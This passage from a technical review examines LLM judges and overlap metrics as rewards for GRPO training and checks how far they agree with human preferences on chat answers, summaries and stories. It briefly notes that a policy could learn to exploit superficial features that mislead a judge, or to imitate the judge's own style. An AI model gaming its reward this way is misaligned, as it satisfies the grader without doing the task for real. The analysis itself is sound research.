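The format without a critique came first or tied for first only three times, even though leaving the critique out should prevent the same mistake. The two formats differ only in what the prompt requests and what the judge writes after its verdict, so prompt wording or chance probably explains part of the gap. In the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter policy, putting the verdict first gained a total of 0.014 across three tests and lost 0.035 on the fourth. These scores came from the best checkpoint of each run, which makes small differences even less reliable.

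Judging all the criteria in one call saves computation, but it produced a better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons. It made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. With that judge, the share of science groups in which every rollout got the same reward rose from 4.7% to 25.3% for one policy and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other. Such groups provide no learning signal in GRPO. Using a single call affected the larger judge much less.

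### More accurate judgments, worse policies

Zhang and colleagues also measured each judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers that the policies had written during training. Accuracy didn't reliably predict which format would train a better policy. With the larger judge, ratings were less accurate than true/false verdicts in all four settings, but they produced better policies on seven of eight tests. A plausible explanation is that ratings can break ties, because two rollouts that correctly get the same true/false verdict can still get different ratings, even if those ratings are somewhat inaccurate.

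The accuracy figures for the two formats aren't fully comparable because a rating that is one point off counts as 90% correct, while a true/false verdict is either right or wrong. Putting the verdict before the critique, which doesn't require converting rating errors into accuracy, gave the highest accuracy of the three critique formats in five of eight settings and also produced better policies in training.

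The correct labels came from three stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, not from people. GPT-OSS-120B also graded the finished policies. If it overrates a certain kind of answer, a judge that also overrates those answers may look more accurate, and a policy that learns to write them may look better. The experiment therefore shows how well small judges agree with larger models and how highly one of those models rates the policies' answers. Doctors, scientists or ordinary readers may prefer different answers.

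### Rewards from rankings and tournaments

Several methods from 2026 have the judge compare rollouts instead of scoring them. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores are hard to calibrate because the judge has to place long, complicated answers to different questions on one scale, so the same score may stand for different levels of quality. GRPO already removes part of this problem, since a judge that is generous on one prompt is generous to every rollout in the group. But scores may also bunch together within a group, or reach the top of the scale as the policy learns to satisfy the easiest criteria.

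In a tournament of eight rollouts, the judge compares four random pairs, then pairs up the four winners, then compares the last two. Each win earns a point, so the champion gets three points, the runner-up two, the other semi-finalists one each and the rest none. The second-best rollout gets no points if it meets the best one in the first round, so Yang and colleagues repeat the tournament with new pairings and add up the points. They also tested groups of four from which two rollouts advance.

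The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned to search the web and write research reports. On Deep Research Bench, a test of such reports, the best tournament setting scored 55.09 after two passes through the training prompts. Comparing all pairs scored 50.57, and the best method that scored each rollout separately reached 50.71. However, 55.09 was the best of ten tournament settings, each trained once, and four of the ten scored below 50.71. The same 72-billion-parameter judge both supplied the rewards and graded the test, so the result may partly reflect that judge's biases.

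Wang and colleagues count how many comparisons each rollout wins, either against the rest of its group or against a fixed set of answers from a frozen model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with a judge of the same size. The policy scored 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2 when the reward was the judge's probability of preferring a rollout to the policy's own most likely answer, and 41.3% when the reward counted wins against the fixed answers. For the higher score, the judge voted eight times on each comparison. With one vote, the policy scored 39.4%, so about a third of the improvement came from the extra votes.

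*RankBuffer* turns a ranking of the rollouts into evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 57.27 on four benchmarks, compared with 53.44 for the best method that scores each rollout separately. Here too, the same judge gave the rewards and graded the benchmarks.

Fixed comparison answers did much worse in these experiments than in Wang and colleagues' own. Training with a reward that counted wins against seven fixed answers gave an average of 51.61, below the 53.06 from GRPO with single scores. As the policy improves, its rollouts may soon beat all seven answers and so tie again. *RankBuffer* avoids this by adding the policy's better answers to its stored set during training. Freezing the set after the first pass through the prompts lowered the average from 57.27 to 55.01.

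Rankings discard the size of the differences between rollouts. If the judge's choices are consistent, eight rollouts always get 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, whether they are nearly identical or very different, so the number of wins doesn't reflect how much better one rollout is than another, contrary to what Wang and colleagues argue. If eight explanations of tides are equally good, a tie is correct, even though ties deprive GRPO of information. Forcing a ranking would produce advantages as large as those from ranking a mix of good and terrible explanations.

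### What the judge costs

Chang and colleagues timed a fast version of BLEU that ran about 48 times as fast as an 8-billion-parameter reward model, but the implementation they used in training was only about eight times as fast as the reward model. An LLM judge that writes out its reasoning needs even more computation than a reward model of the same size. The 8-billion-parameter judge that Liu and colleagues trained wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per score.

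Liu and colleagues trained the policy on four machines with eight GPUs each and ran the reasoning judge on another four. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge alone used about 3,840 GPU-hours. Comparing every pair of rollouts on the same hardware took roughly six times as long as scoring each rollout individually.

Making fewer judge calls doesn't necessarily shorten training. With eight rollouts per prompt, a single tournament requires seven calls and scoring each rollout separately requires eight. Yet training took Yang and colleagues about 60 hours with single tournaments, an average of 11 hours with separate scores, and 89 hours when they compared all pairs. Separate scoring calls can all run at once, but each round of a tournament has to wait for the previous one.

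*RankBuffer* compares judge use most broadly, because each method trained the same policy with the same judge for 200 steps. The table gives total judge use during training and the policy's average score on the four benchmarks.

| Reward | Judge calls (thousands) | Tokens read and written by the judge (millions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per rollout (GRPO) | 31 | 25 | 53.1 |
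| One score per criterion (GDPO) | 144 | 87 | 48.6 |
| *RankBuffer* | 37 | 89 | 57.3 |
| Three tournaments | 84 | 157 | 56.8 |
| Wins over all pairs | 104 | 201 | 57.7 |

Scoring the criteria separately more than tripled the token count and produced a worse policy. GDPO also normalises each criterion's scores before combining them, so this result doesn't show that the separate calls caused the decline. Counting wins over all pairs gave the highest average. *RankBuffer* came within half a point of that average with less than half the tokens, but used about 3.5 times as many as single scores did.

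## Checking graders against human preference on instructions and summaries

Checking a grader's agreement with people takes far fewer resources than a training run, so it makes sense to do it first. Published checks seem to conflict. BLEU agreed with people nearly as well as two reward models did on answers to chatbot prompts, while ROUGE-L did little better than guessing on news summaries.

### Running the check

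The check needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label in each pair for the answer a person preferred. The grader scores both answers, and the agreement rate is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. If people prefer the sandcastle explanation of tides and ROUGE-L gives it a lower score than the other answer, that pair lowers ROUGE-L's agreement rate. Ideally, the prompts resemble the training prompts and the answers are sampled from the policy being trained.

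Random guessing agrees with human preferences 50% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer often does better, since people tend to prefer longer answers, so a grader that barely beats this rule may add little to it. People also disagree with each other, which limits how often any grader can agree with them.

For an agreement rate p on n pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

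A rate of 74% has a margin of error of about 6 points when measured on 200 pairs and about 3 points on 900. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

When two graders score the same pairs, only the pairs they disagree on show which grader is better. Suppose one grader is right on 30 more pairs than the other. If they disagree on 100 pairs, the split is 65 to 35, which a fair coin would almost never produce. If they disagree on 400, the split is 215 to 185, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven.

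Measuring agreement between graders and people requires a rule for ties. Discarding ties removes the closest pairs, so agreement rates with and without them aren't comparable. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and LLM judges compared research ideas and could call a tie. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict as a person 63.7% of the time and chose the opposite idea 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, only one of them called a tie.

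*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns that a judge that matches the human majority more often than two people match each other hasn't necessarily outperformed anyone. Suppose each person independently picks the more popular of two answers 70% of the time. Two people then agree on 58% of pairs, but one person agrees with the majority of five others on 63%, because a majority vote averages out individual differences.

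A fairer test removes one person from the panel and compares how often that person and the judge agree with the rest. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used this test for the persuasiveness of arguments. In 84.1% of comparisons, its judge agreed with the remaining people at least as often as the removed person did. The judge also matched the majority 72% of the time, while pairs of people agreed only 56% of the time.

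He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, got a less favourable result for judges on three datasets of code summaries, code-change descriptions and code readability. The best judges from the original studies agreed with the panel less than a held-out person did. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges did not consistently improve agreement. Some judges had appeared to beat people on the texts people disagreed about most, but selecting texts on which particular raters disagree automatically lowers those raters' agreement. When He and colleagues put a held-out person in the judge's place, that person had the same apparent advantage on one measure of code summaries.

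For true/false verdicts, a single agreement rate hides two kinds of error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones. If half of a policy's answers are good, this judge accepts 60% of them, and if 80% are good, it accepts 78%. An improvement of 30 points therefore looks like one of 18. The true share of good answers is

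θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share the judge accepts, q₁ the share of good answers it accepts and q₀ the share of bad answers it rejects. People have to label some answers to estimate q₀ and q₁. If they labelled 100 good and 100 bad answers, the corrected figure of 50% would still have a margin of error of about 9 points.

### BLEU and reward models on chatbot answers

Chang and colleagues checked agreement on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They discarded ties, as well as prompts and answers shorter than 10 words or longer than 512 tokens, and sampled 900 pairs. Some models that wrote references refused some prompts, which left 889 pairs.

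| Grader | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| BLEU, reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 60.9% |
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The last figure is uncertain because the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the same model, so BLEU was either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind. A gap of 3.4 points is about 30 pairs, and whether it is due to chance depends on how many pairs the two graders judged differently. With five references, BLEU beat the length rule by 9 points, and the reward models beat it by about 12.

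One prompt shows how matching words with a reference answer can pick out the better response. The task was to give the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The response with the higher BLEU score, 0.18 against 0.10, had the same figure as the reference, 6.1 billion, and the same headings for the two languages.

The choice of reference made a large difference. BLEU did worse than the length rule when the reference came from a model with half a billion parameters. ROUGE-L and BLEU had about the same agreement rate when both used one reference written by Claude.

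Chang and colleagues also averaged BLEU with a reward model, after standardizing both scores (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation). Even with a single reference, the average matched human preferences more often than either grader alone. This makes sense if the two make different mistakes, since one can then correct the other.

A language model sorted about 18,000 Arena pairs into six domains. BLEU came closest to the reward models in writing (including role-play, summaries and editing) and in code. It did poorly in maths and reasoning, where correct answers can look very different. The multilingual group had only 278 pairs, so its agreement rates have margins of error of about 5 points.

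### ROUGE-L and prompted judges on news summaries

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence against ROUGE-L. Three experts rated summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles, scoring each from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Fabbri and colleagues ranked the systems once by average rating and once by ROUGE-L score, computed against 11 reference summaries per article.

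They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau (τ), which depends on how many pairs of systems the two rankings put in the same order (*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, 2022). Without ties, the rankings agree on a share (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs, so a tau of zero is no better than guessing. ROUGE-L's tau was 0.07 for coherence, 0.15 for consistency, 0.26 for fluency and 0.24 for relevance, so it put between 54% and 63% of the pairs in the right order. For consistency, ranking the systems by summary length would have got 71% right, compared with ROUGE-L's 57%.

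A metric can be much better at ranking systems than at ranking several texts for one prompt. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) measured both on the SummEval data with Spearman's rho. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, had a correlation of 0.744 with consistency ratings across systems but only 0.153 across summaries of the same article. Averaging over 100 articles cancels out many of a metric's mistakes, but GRPO compares individual texts for one prompt, without that averaging. ROUGE-L had weak correlations in both cases, 0.112 across systems and 0.111 within articles.

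Prompted judges do better at ranking summaries of one article. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a definition of each quality and a list of evaluation steps, then averaged 20 sampled scores. The table shows Spearman correlations with the experts' average ratings. The last column, from Gao and colleagues, shows how closely each expert's ratings followed that average.

| Quality | ROUGE-L | GPT-4 judge | One expert |
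|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.128 | 0.582 | 0.790–0.889 |
| Consistency | 0.115 | 0.507 | 0.712–0.843 |
| Fluency | 0.105 | 0.506 | 0.613–0.847 |
| Relevance | 0.311 | 0.547 | 0.743–0.767 |
| Average | 0.165 | 0.514 | |

The experts' figures are too high for a fair comparison because each expert's ratings are part of the average and the experts revised some of their scores after seeing one another's. This revision raised their agreement from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Ratings by paid crowd workers had almost no correlation with the experts', so a grader's agreement with human ratings also depends on whose ratings are used.

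A judge's agreement with human ratings also depends on its prompt. When Gao and colleagues added definitions and step-by-step instructions to ChatGPT's prompt, its correlation with human consistency ratings fell from 0.435 to 0.338 within articles and from 0.833 to −0.149 across systems. The agreement check therefore has to use the exact prompt that the judge will use to produce rewards.

Ties are a problem here too. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) found that GPT-4 gave full marks for consistency to all 100 summaries by one system. The experts' average for that system was 4.96 out of 5, so GPT-4 was nearly right. But ties like these give GRPO no training signal.

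### Why overlap metrics did better on chatbot answers

Correlations and agreement rates use different scales, so comparing them requires a conversion. Within articles, ROUGE-L's average tau was 0.128 and the GPT-4 judge's was 0.418, which correspond to agreement with human judgments on about 56% and 71% of pairs. On a separate set of paired summaries, Gao and colleagues measured 56.5% for ROUGE-L and 61.8% for ChatGPT. The remaining question is why ROUGE-L reached roughly 56% on summaries when, on chatbot answers, it did about as well as BLEU, which reached about 72% to 74%.

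Better references probably explain part of it. The SummEval experts rated the original reference summaries 3.26 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 4.18 for BART, a neural system, and 4.16 for a rule that copies the article's first three sentences. Some references contained links and advertisements for other articles. ROUGE-L was therefore rewarding similarity to texts that were often worse than the ones it was scoring. By contrast, Chang and colleagues used references from strong recent models, and changing only the writer of the reference moved BLEU by more than 11 points. However, 10 of SummEval's 11 references per article came from a later collection, and ROUGE-L still did badly, so adding references isn't enough.

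*RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the reference's similarity to the answers also matters. With GPT-4's answer to each prompt as the reference, BERTScore agreed with people more often when the reference was closer to the answers being compared.

They then had GPT-4 revise one of the two answers and used the revision as the reference. This raised the accuracy of several metrics, including BLEU, by 3 to 10 points. But a metric that compares an answer with GPT-4's revision of it partly measures how much GPT-4 changed, so much of the improvement may come from GPT-4's judgment. Using GPT-4 also removes most of the metric's cost advantage.

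Pairs with large differences in quality are easier for any grader to judge. Gehrmann discusses a translation benchmark that separates pairs with large differences in human ratings from pairs with small ones. The models tested were almost perfect on the easy pairs, while GPT-4o got between 61% and 80% of the hard pairs right, depending on the languages. CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, was more accurate than GPT-4o on hard translations from English but less accurate on translations into English.

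Chatbot Arena compares different models, and Chang and colleagues had already removed the ties, so many of their pairs were probably easy to rank. Easy pairs can't be the whole explanation either, because the SummEval systems also varied widely in quality. ROUGE-L ranked those systems least accurately on coherence, even though their average coherence scores ranged from 2.28 to 4.18. Still, four rollouts from the same policy are likely to be closer in quality than answers from two different chatbots, so 74% probably overstates how well BLEU would rank them.

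The tasks also differ. All summaries of an article draw on the same names and events, so a confused summary can share as many words with the reference as a clear one. A chatbot answer may contain the wrong number, use the wrong language or ignore the requested format, and each mistake changes the words. Arena voters also tend to prefer longer answers, and BLEU's brevity penalty often favoured the longer answer because Claude's references were longer than most of the answers. Neither the penalty nor the matching runs of words produced high agreement on their own.

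In older studies, the instructions given to annotators affect how well ROUGE agrees with human scores. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) points out that ROUGE correlates well with these scores when annotators rate a summary by comparing it with the reference. This helps explain ROUGE's early success, since Lin's annotators made that comparison, but not BLEU's success on Chatbot Arena, where voters saw no reference.

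Reference quality has the most direct support of these explanations, because Chang and colleagues varied it while keeping the answers and votes fixed. Anyone considering an overlap metric should therefore check it against human preference using the references they plan to train on.

### How often current judges agree with people

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that an early study found strong judges agreed with people on more than 80% of general chat comparisons. Agreement is lower on other tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured GPT-4's agreement with people at 81.2% on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and 70.9% on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions.

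Newer LLM judges still often disagree with people. *DSArena* (2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 users who compared reports by AI data analysts. On a sample of 500 pairs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with the users 67.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and GPT-5.6 Luna 66.2%, each with a margin of about 4 points. Across all the votes, the report with more words won 68.3% of the time, so always picking the longer report would have done about as well as the judges.

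This doesn't mean the users wanted more words, because longer reports also tended to contain more tables and figures and to come from better models. After accounting for the model and eight other features, *DSArena* found no clear effect of word count, but tables and figures still had a clear effect.

The users may also be at fault for some of the disagreement. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. Each judge chose the more correct report in at least two-thirds of these pairs, while the users chose it in 40.5%. This is weak evidence that the judges were right, because they also decided which report was more correct. But it illustrates that a grader can agree less with people by giving accuracy more weight than they do.

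People and LLM judges agree more often on narrow questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), both decided whether a chatbot's response committed a specific violation. The judge agreed with individual people on 86.7% of verdicts, and people agreed with each other on 88.9%. This supports using rubrics with concrete criteria, although agreement on each criterion doesn't guarantee that the total score will match people's overall preference.

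LLM judges agree with people less on matters of taste. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare chatbot responses containing advertisements, with ties allowed. The best of eight prompted judges matched about half of the human verdicts, while random guessing among the three options would match a third. A majority vote of all eight did worse than a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences.

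A vote among LLM judges helps little when they make the same mistakes. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, the two judges gave the same verdict 82% of the time, compared with 44% for two people. Gehrmann found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on whether an article supported its summary in 89% of cases, while human raters agreed in 73%. Yet no LLM judge had a correlation above 0.50 with the human labels, while a model fine-tuned on labels from the same dataset reached 0.59. Two judges may agree because they share a bias, so a second judge is a weaker check on the first than its accuracy suggests.

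### Length, position and self-preference

Length bias is a problem when a judge favours long answers more than people do. In *DSArena*, people chose the report with more words 2.9 points more often than the judges did, so the judges showed no sign of excess length bias.

Average agreement can hide a bias that appears only on certain texts. LLMBar is a benchmark that includes pairs designed to make the worse answer look attractive. In the comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, two small fine-tuned judges, PandaLM-7B and Auto-J-13B, were each right on about 75% of MT-Bench pairs but only 32% and 36% of LLMBar pairs. Both did worse than guessing on LLMBar, which suggests that superficial features consistently misled them. A policy could learn to produce such features. GPT-4 scored 72.6% on LLMBar and 79.9% when its prompt included its own answer as a reference, but adding the reference lowered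 its accuracy on AlpacaFarm from 70.9% to 67.7%.

When a judge compares two answers, their order can change the verdict. The usual remedy for this position bias is to run each comparison in both orders. *Distill, Debate, Discover* did this and recorded a tie when each idea won once. Scoring each answer in a separate prompt avoids the problem.

Self-preference is the tendency of a judge to overrate text by its own model or a similar one. Liu, Iter and colleagues used GPT-4 to score news summaries by people and by GPT-3.5. On average, GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's summaries higher even when human annotators had preferred the human-written ones. However, the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so their preferences were an unreliable standard.

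*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* reports that later work links self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, as well as to which model wrote it. A fixed bonus for one model's writing would cancel out in GRPO. But some rollouts in a group will be more familiar to the judge than others, so a preference for familiar text would push the policy towards writing like the judge.

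## Checking graders against human judgement of creative writing

One writing prompt is set in an afterlife where people must fight every insect and animal they ever killed, and its main character is an exterminator. In one response, the narrator has been fighting raccoons and skunks for 3,000 years. Another writer could respond with a courtroom comedy in which a wasp demands an apology. If the first story were the reference, ROUGE-L would give the comedy a low score, and would probably score it lower the more original its plot and language were. An LLM judge doesn't need a reference, but it does need a standard for what makes a good story, and readers' standards differ.

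### How far readers agree

In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) built HANNA, a dataset of 1,056 stories with human ratings. For each of 96 prompts, it has one story by a person and one by each of ten language systems. Three crowd workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity.

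The reliability of the three-person averages ranged from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity, where 1 is perfect. This figure, an intraclass correlation, is roughly the correlation to expect between one panel's averages and those of a second panel of three. It also limits how well any grader can do. If a grader matched the readers' shared opinion exactly, its correlation with the panel's averages would still be only about

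r_max = √reliability

That gives 0.53 for surprise and 0.75 for complexity. A grader whose scores correlate at 0.3 with ratings of surprise is therefore at more than half the maximum possible correlation.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, attribute conflicting evaluations of AI fiction partly to differences between readers. They list HANNA's use of crowd workers instead of literary experts as one of its limitations, but careful readers disagree too. For *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026), three of its authors rated very short stories. In one, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money, then looks for something else he can afford. Two annotators gave the story full marks for logic, and one of them explained that Evan might still have had some everyday cash. The third gave it the lowest mark because someone without money can't afford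 anything, which also fits the text.

### ROUGE-L and BLEU on stories

Chhun, Colombo and colleagues compared 72 automatic metrics with HANNA's human ratings. For each prompt, they measured how well a metric's ranking of the ten machine-written stories matched the human ranking, then averaged the results over the prompts. They note that this is the correlation that matters if the metric is used as a reward. The ten stories for a prompt resemble a GRPO group, except that each came from a different system.

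Neither ROUGE-L nor BLEU was among the five best metrics listed for any criterion, so the fifth-best correlation for each criterion is an upper limit for both. The table gives correlations as Kendall's tau.

| Criterion | Reliability of human ratings | Best metric | Upper limit for ROUGE-L and BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Empathy | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
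| Surprise | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Engagement | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.19 means that a metric puts 60% of pairs in the right order, and 0.40 means 70%.

ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the reference's words that a story contains, had a tau of 0.41 with complexity, but story length alone had a tau of 0.40. Longer stories match more of the reference's words and have more room for the characters and descriptions that earned points for complexity, so the metric may have measured little besides length.

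HANNA's stories also came from GPT-2 and other early systems. The best system averaged 2.73 out of 5, while the human stories averaged 3.76. Many of the machine-written stories made little sense, and a count of repeated three-word sequences was among the best predictors of coherence. A current model's rollouts probably differ less in such obvious ways, which would make them harder for an overlap metric to rank.

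Liu, Muston and colleagues give more direct evidence about ROUGE-L. They use an older dataset called TimeTravel, where the task is to rewrite the ending of a five-sentence story after one event changes. They report that in earlier work on this dataset, BERTScore correlated positively with all three human ratings, while ROUGE-L and BLEU did not.

One example shows how ROUGE-L can score an ending that contradicts the story above one that fits it. In the original story, Kimmy goes on a school trip to Paris, but in the changed version her plane crashes and everyone on board dies. The human ending mentions the museums she had wanted to see and then her funeral. A model fine-tuned on human endings kept the original ending, in which the class goes shopping and sightseeing. Another model wrote that searchers found the wreckage at the bottom of the ocean. Compared with the human ending, the sightseeing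 ending gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.38 and the wreckage ending gets 0.17. The people who wrote the references had reused much of the original wording, so a model that copies the original ending scores well even when that ending no longer makes sense.

ROUGE-L and human judgement also disagreed on average. The fine-tuned model scored 0.84 on ROUGE-L over the whole test set, and the other model scored 0.30. A reader who didn't know which model had written which story preferred the second model's version 72% of the time. The only reader was one of the paper's authors. With 50 pairs of stories, the margin of error is about 12 points.

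The "writing" prompts that Chang and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena included summaries and editing, which may explain why BLEU succeeded on them despite the results above. When someone asks for a shorter version of an email, the email determines most of the content, so two good answers will share many words, whereas the exterminator prompt determines very little. Chang and colleagues did not report agreement on fiction separately, so their result supports BLEU for a mixture of everyday writing tasks but doesn't show whether it works for stories. Better references might also help on stories, since theirs came from strong recent models and HANNA's came from Reddit users.

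### Reddit votes as human preferences

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges on 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people reply to each other's prompts with stories. The stories averaged 550 words, and the preferred story in each pair was the one with more upvotes.

Raw vote counts are a poor measure of preference because older stories have had more time to collect votes. Fein and colleagues used a pair only if the story with more votes was also the newer one. They also required at least ten votes for each story and a gap of at least 25% between the two vote counts. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often and a grader could not beat chance by always choosing the longer one.

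| Grader | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| Fine-tuned judge that writes its reasoning first | 72% |
| Fine-tuned judge that only names the better story | 78% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 78% |

The last three graders were trained on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum. The five-point advantage over Claude is well outside the margin of error of under two points. But the trained graders had learned what this forum's users like, while the prompted judges had only instructions, some of which described the kind of story Reddit users tend to upvote.

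Votes are useful evidence because they come from people who chose to read the stories, and each total combines many opinions. But a reader who upvotes one story may never have seen the other, and people also vote for social reasons. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist or a clever joke, while many losing ones felt dry or confusing. They also note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. A model trained on these votes learns what suits a popular forum for short fiction, which may not suit a literary magazine or bedtime stories for children.

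Close vote counts are also noisy. A story with 14 votes could be labelled better than one with 10, but 24 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly more than half the time. Some labels must therefore be due to chance, and even an excellent grader would score below 100%. Fein and colleagues don't report how often individual readers agree on these pairs, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining 22% a better grader could gain.

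A smaller test used model-written stories, which are closer to what a grader scores in training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst. Crowd workers preferred its top-ranked story 57% of the time and its bottom-ranked story 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Part of the drop from 78% comes from counting individual choices, which vary more than vote totals. But these pairs were the best and worst of a large set, and stories in a group of eight rollouts would probably have been harder to tell apart.

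### Removing errors and other easy cues

A grader can do well on many preference tests by spotting mistakes. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to build a benchmark of text pairs that differ only in creativity, style and emotional effect. Twenty models responded to writing prompts in English and Chinese, and an automatic filter removed the roughly 15% of responses with serious errors. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point and the two were not too different in length. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

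| Grader | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 14 prompted LLM judges, average | 55% | 52% |
| Best prompted judge in each language | 69% | 63% |
| Four reward models, average | 52% | 53% |
| Three fine-tuned judges that reason first, average | 67% | 62% |
| Best fine-tuned judge | 82% | 73% |

Across both languages, the prompted judges averaged about 54% accuracy at picking the text annotators preferred, not much better than guessing. OpenAI's o3 picked the preferred Chinese text only 42% of the time. That is too far below 50% to be chance, so it must have consistently favoured something the annotators disliked.

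The paper's abstract reports 81.8% accuracy for the fine-tuned judges, which it calls generative reward models, but that is the English result of the best one, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. Ying and colleagues suggest that judging style requires written reasoning, but another judge of the same size and type, built on a different model, reached only 57% in English. Prompted judges that reasoned did no better than those that didn't, and reasoning lowered accuracy in *LitBench*. The choice of base model or training data may matter more than reasoning.

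The average for reward models is also doubtful. Two models have identical English results in all eight genres, which looks like a copying error, and one of the four was built for mathematics.

The benchmark covers much more than fiction, including meeting minutes, product manuals and cover letters. On fiction alone, the prompted judges averaged 53% in English and 66% in Chinese. Different annotators rated the two languages, so their tastes may explain some of that gap. Ying and colleagues also emphasise large differences between genres, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80% on English poetry and 35% on English scripts. Nearly all the judges' scores on English scripts, including that one, are multiples of 1/23, which suggests that there were only 23 pairs, giving a margin of error of about 20 points.

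Disagreement among annotators also limits these scores. When two of three annotators prefer one text, a randomly chosen annotator matches the majority label only two-thirds of the time.

### Rating creativity on a scale

Some LLM judges score each rollout separately, without comparing it to others. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested this format on 200 short stories, half written by Reddit users and half by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, and 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, such as originality, surprise, elaboration and overall creativity. Authorship was hidden from both the judge and the people.

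On the human-written stories, the Kendall correlation with people's ratings was above 0.30 only for elaboration (richness of detail), at 0.31. It was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

The human ratings were a weak standard, because each story had only 2.2 of them on average. If these readers agreed about surprise no more than HANNA's did, even a perfect judge would be expected to reach only about 0.31. On that assumption, the judge's 0.23 for creativity is respectable, but its 0.01 for surprise is still a failure. Most of the readers were native Italian speakers, and the study offered every story in Italian translation, so some may have rated the translation while the judge read the English.

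Llama's scores for model-written stories would be a more immediate problem in training, because GRPO can't learn from a group of stories that all get the same score. Llama gave every model-written story 5 out of 5 for creativity, originality, effectiveness, elaboration, fluency and value. People gave these stories an average of 3.27 for creativity, almost the same as the 3.16 they gave the human-written ones. Using the judge's expected score instead of its written score might separate the stories, though not necessarily in the order readers would choose.

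Tutone and colleagues also found that people's scores for overall creativity were associated mainly with novelty, originality, surprise and value. Llama's scores were associated mainly with elaboration and had no clear relationship with surprise. A policy trained on Llama's creativity scores might therefore learn to add detail.

Measuring unusual wording directly didn't match human judgement well either. The Creativity Index scores a text by how much of its phrasing is absent from a huge collection of web pages, whereas ROUGE-L scores similarity to a reference. The index's correlation with people's creativity ratings was 0.07.

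Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, used more judges and more raters per text. Seven LLMs and five people rated 200 short Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence. Humans wrote half of the texts, and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings.

| Dimension | Human-written | Model-written |
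|---|---|---|
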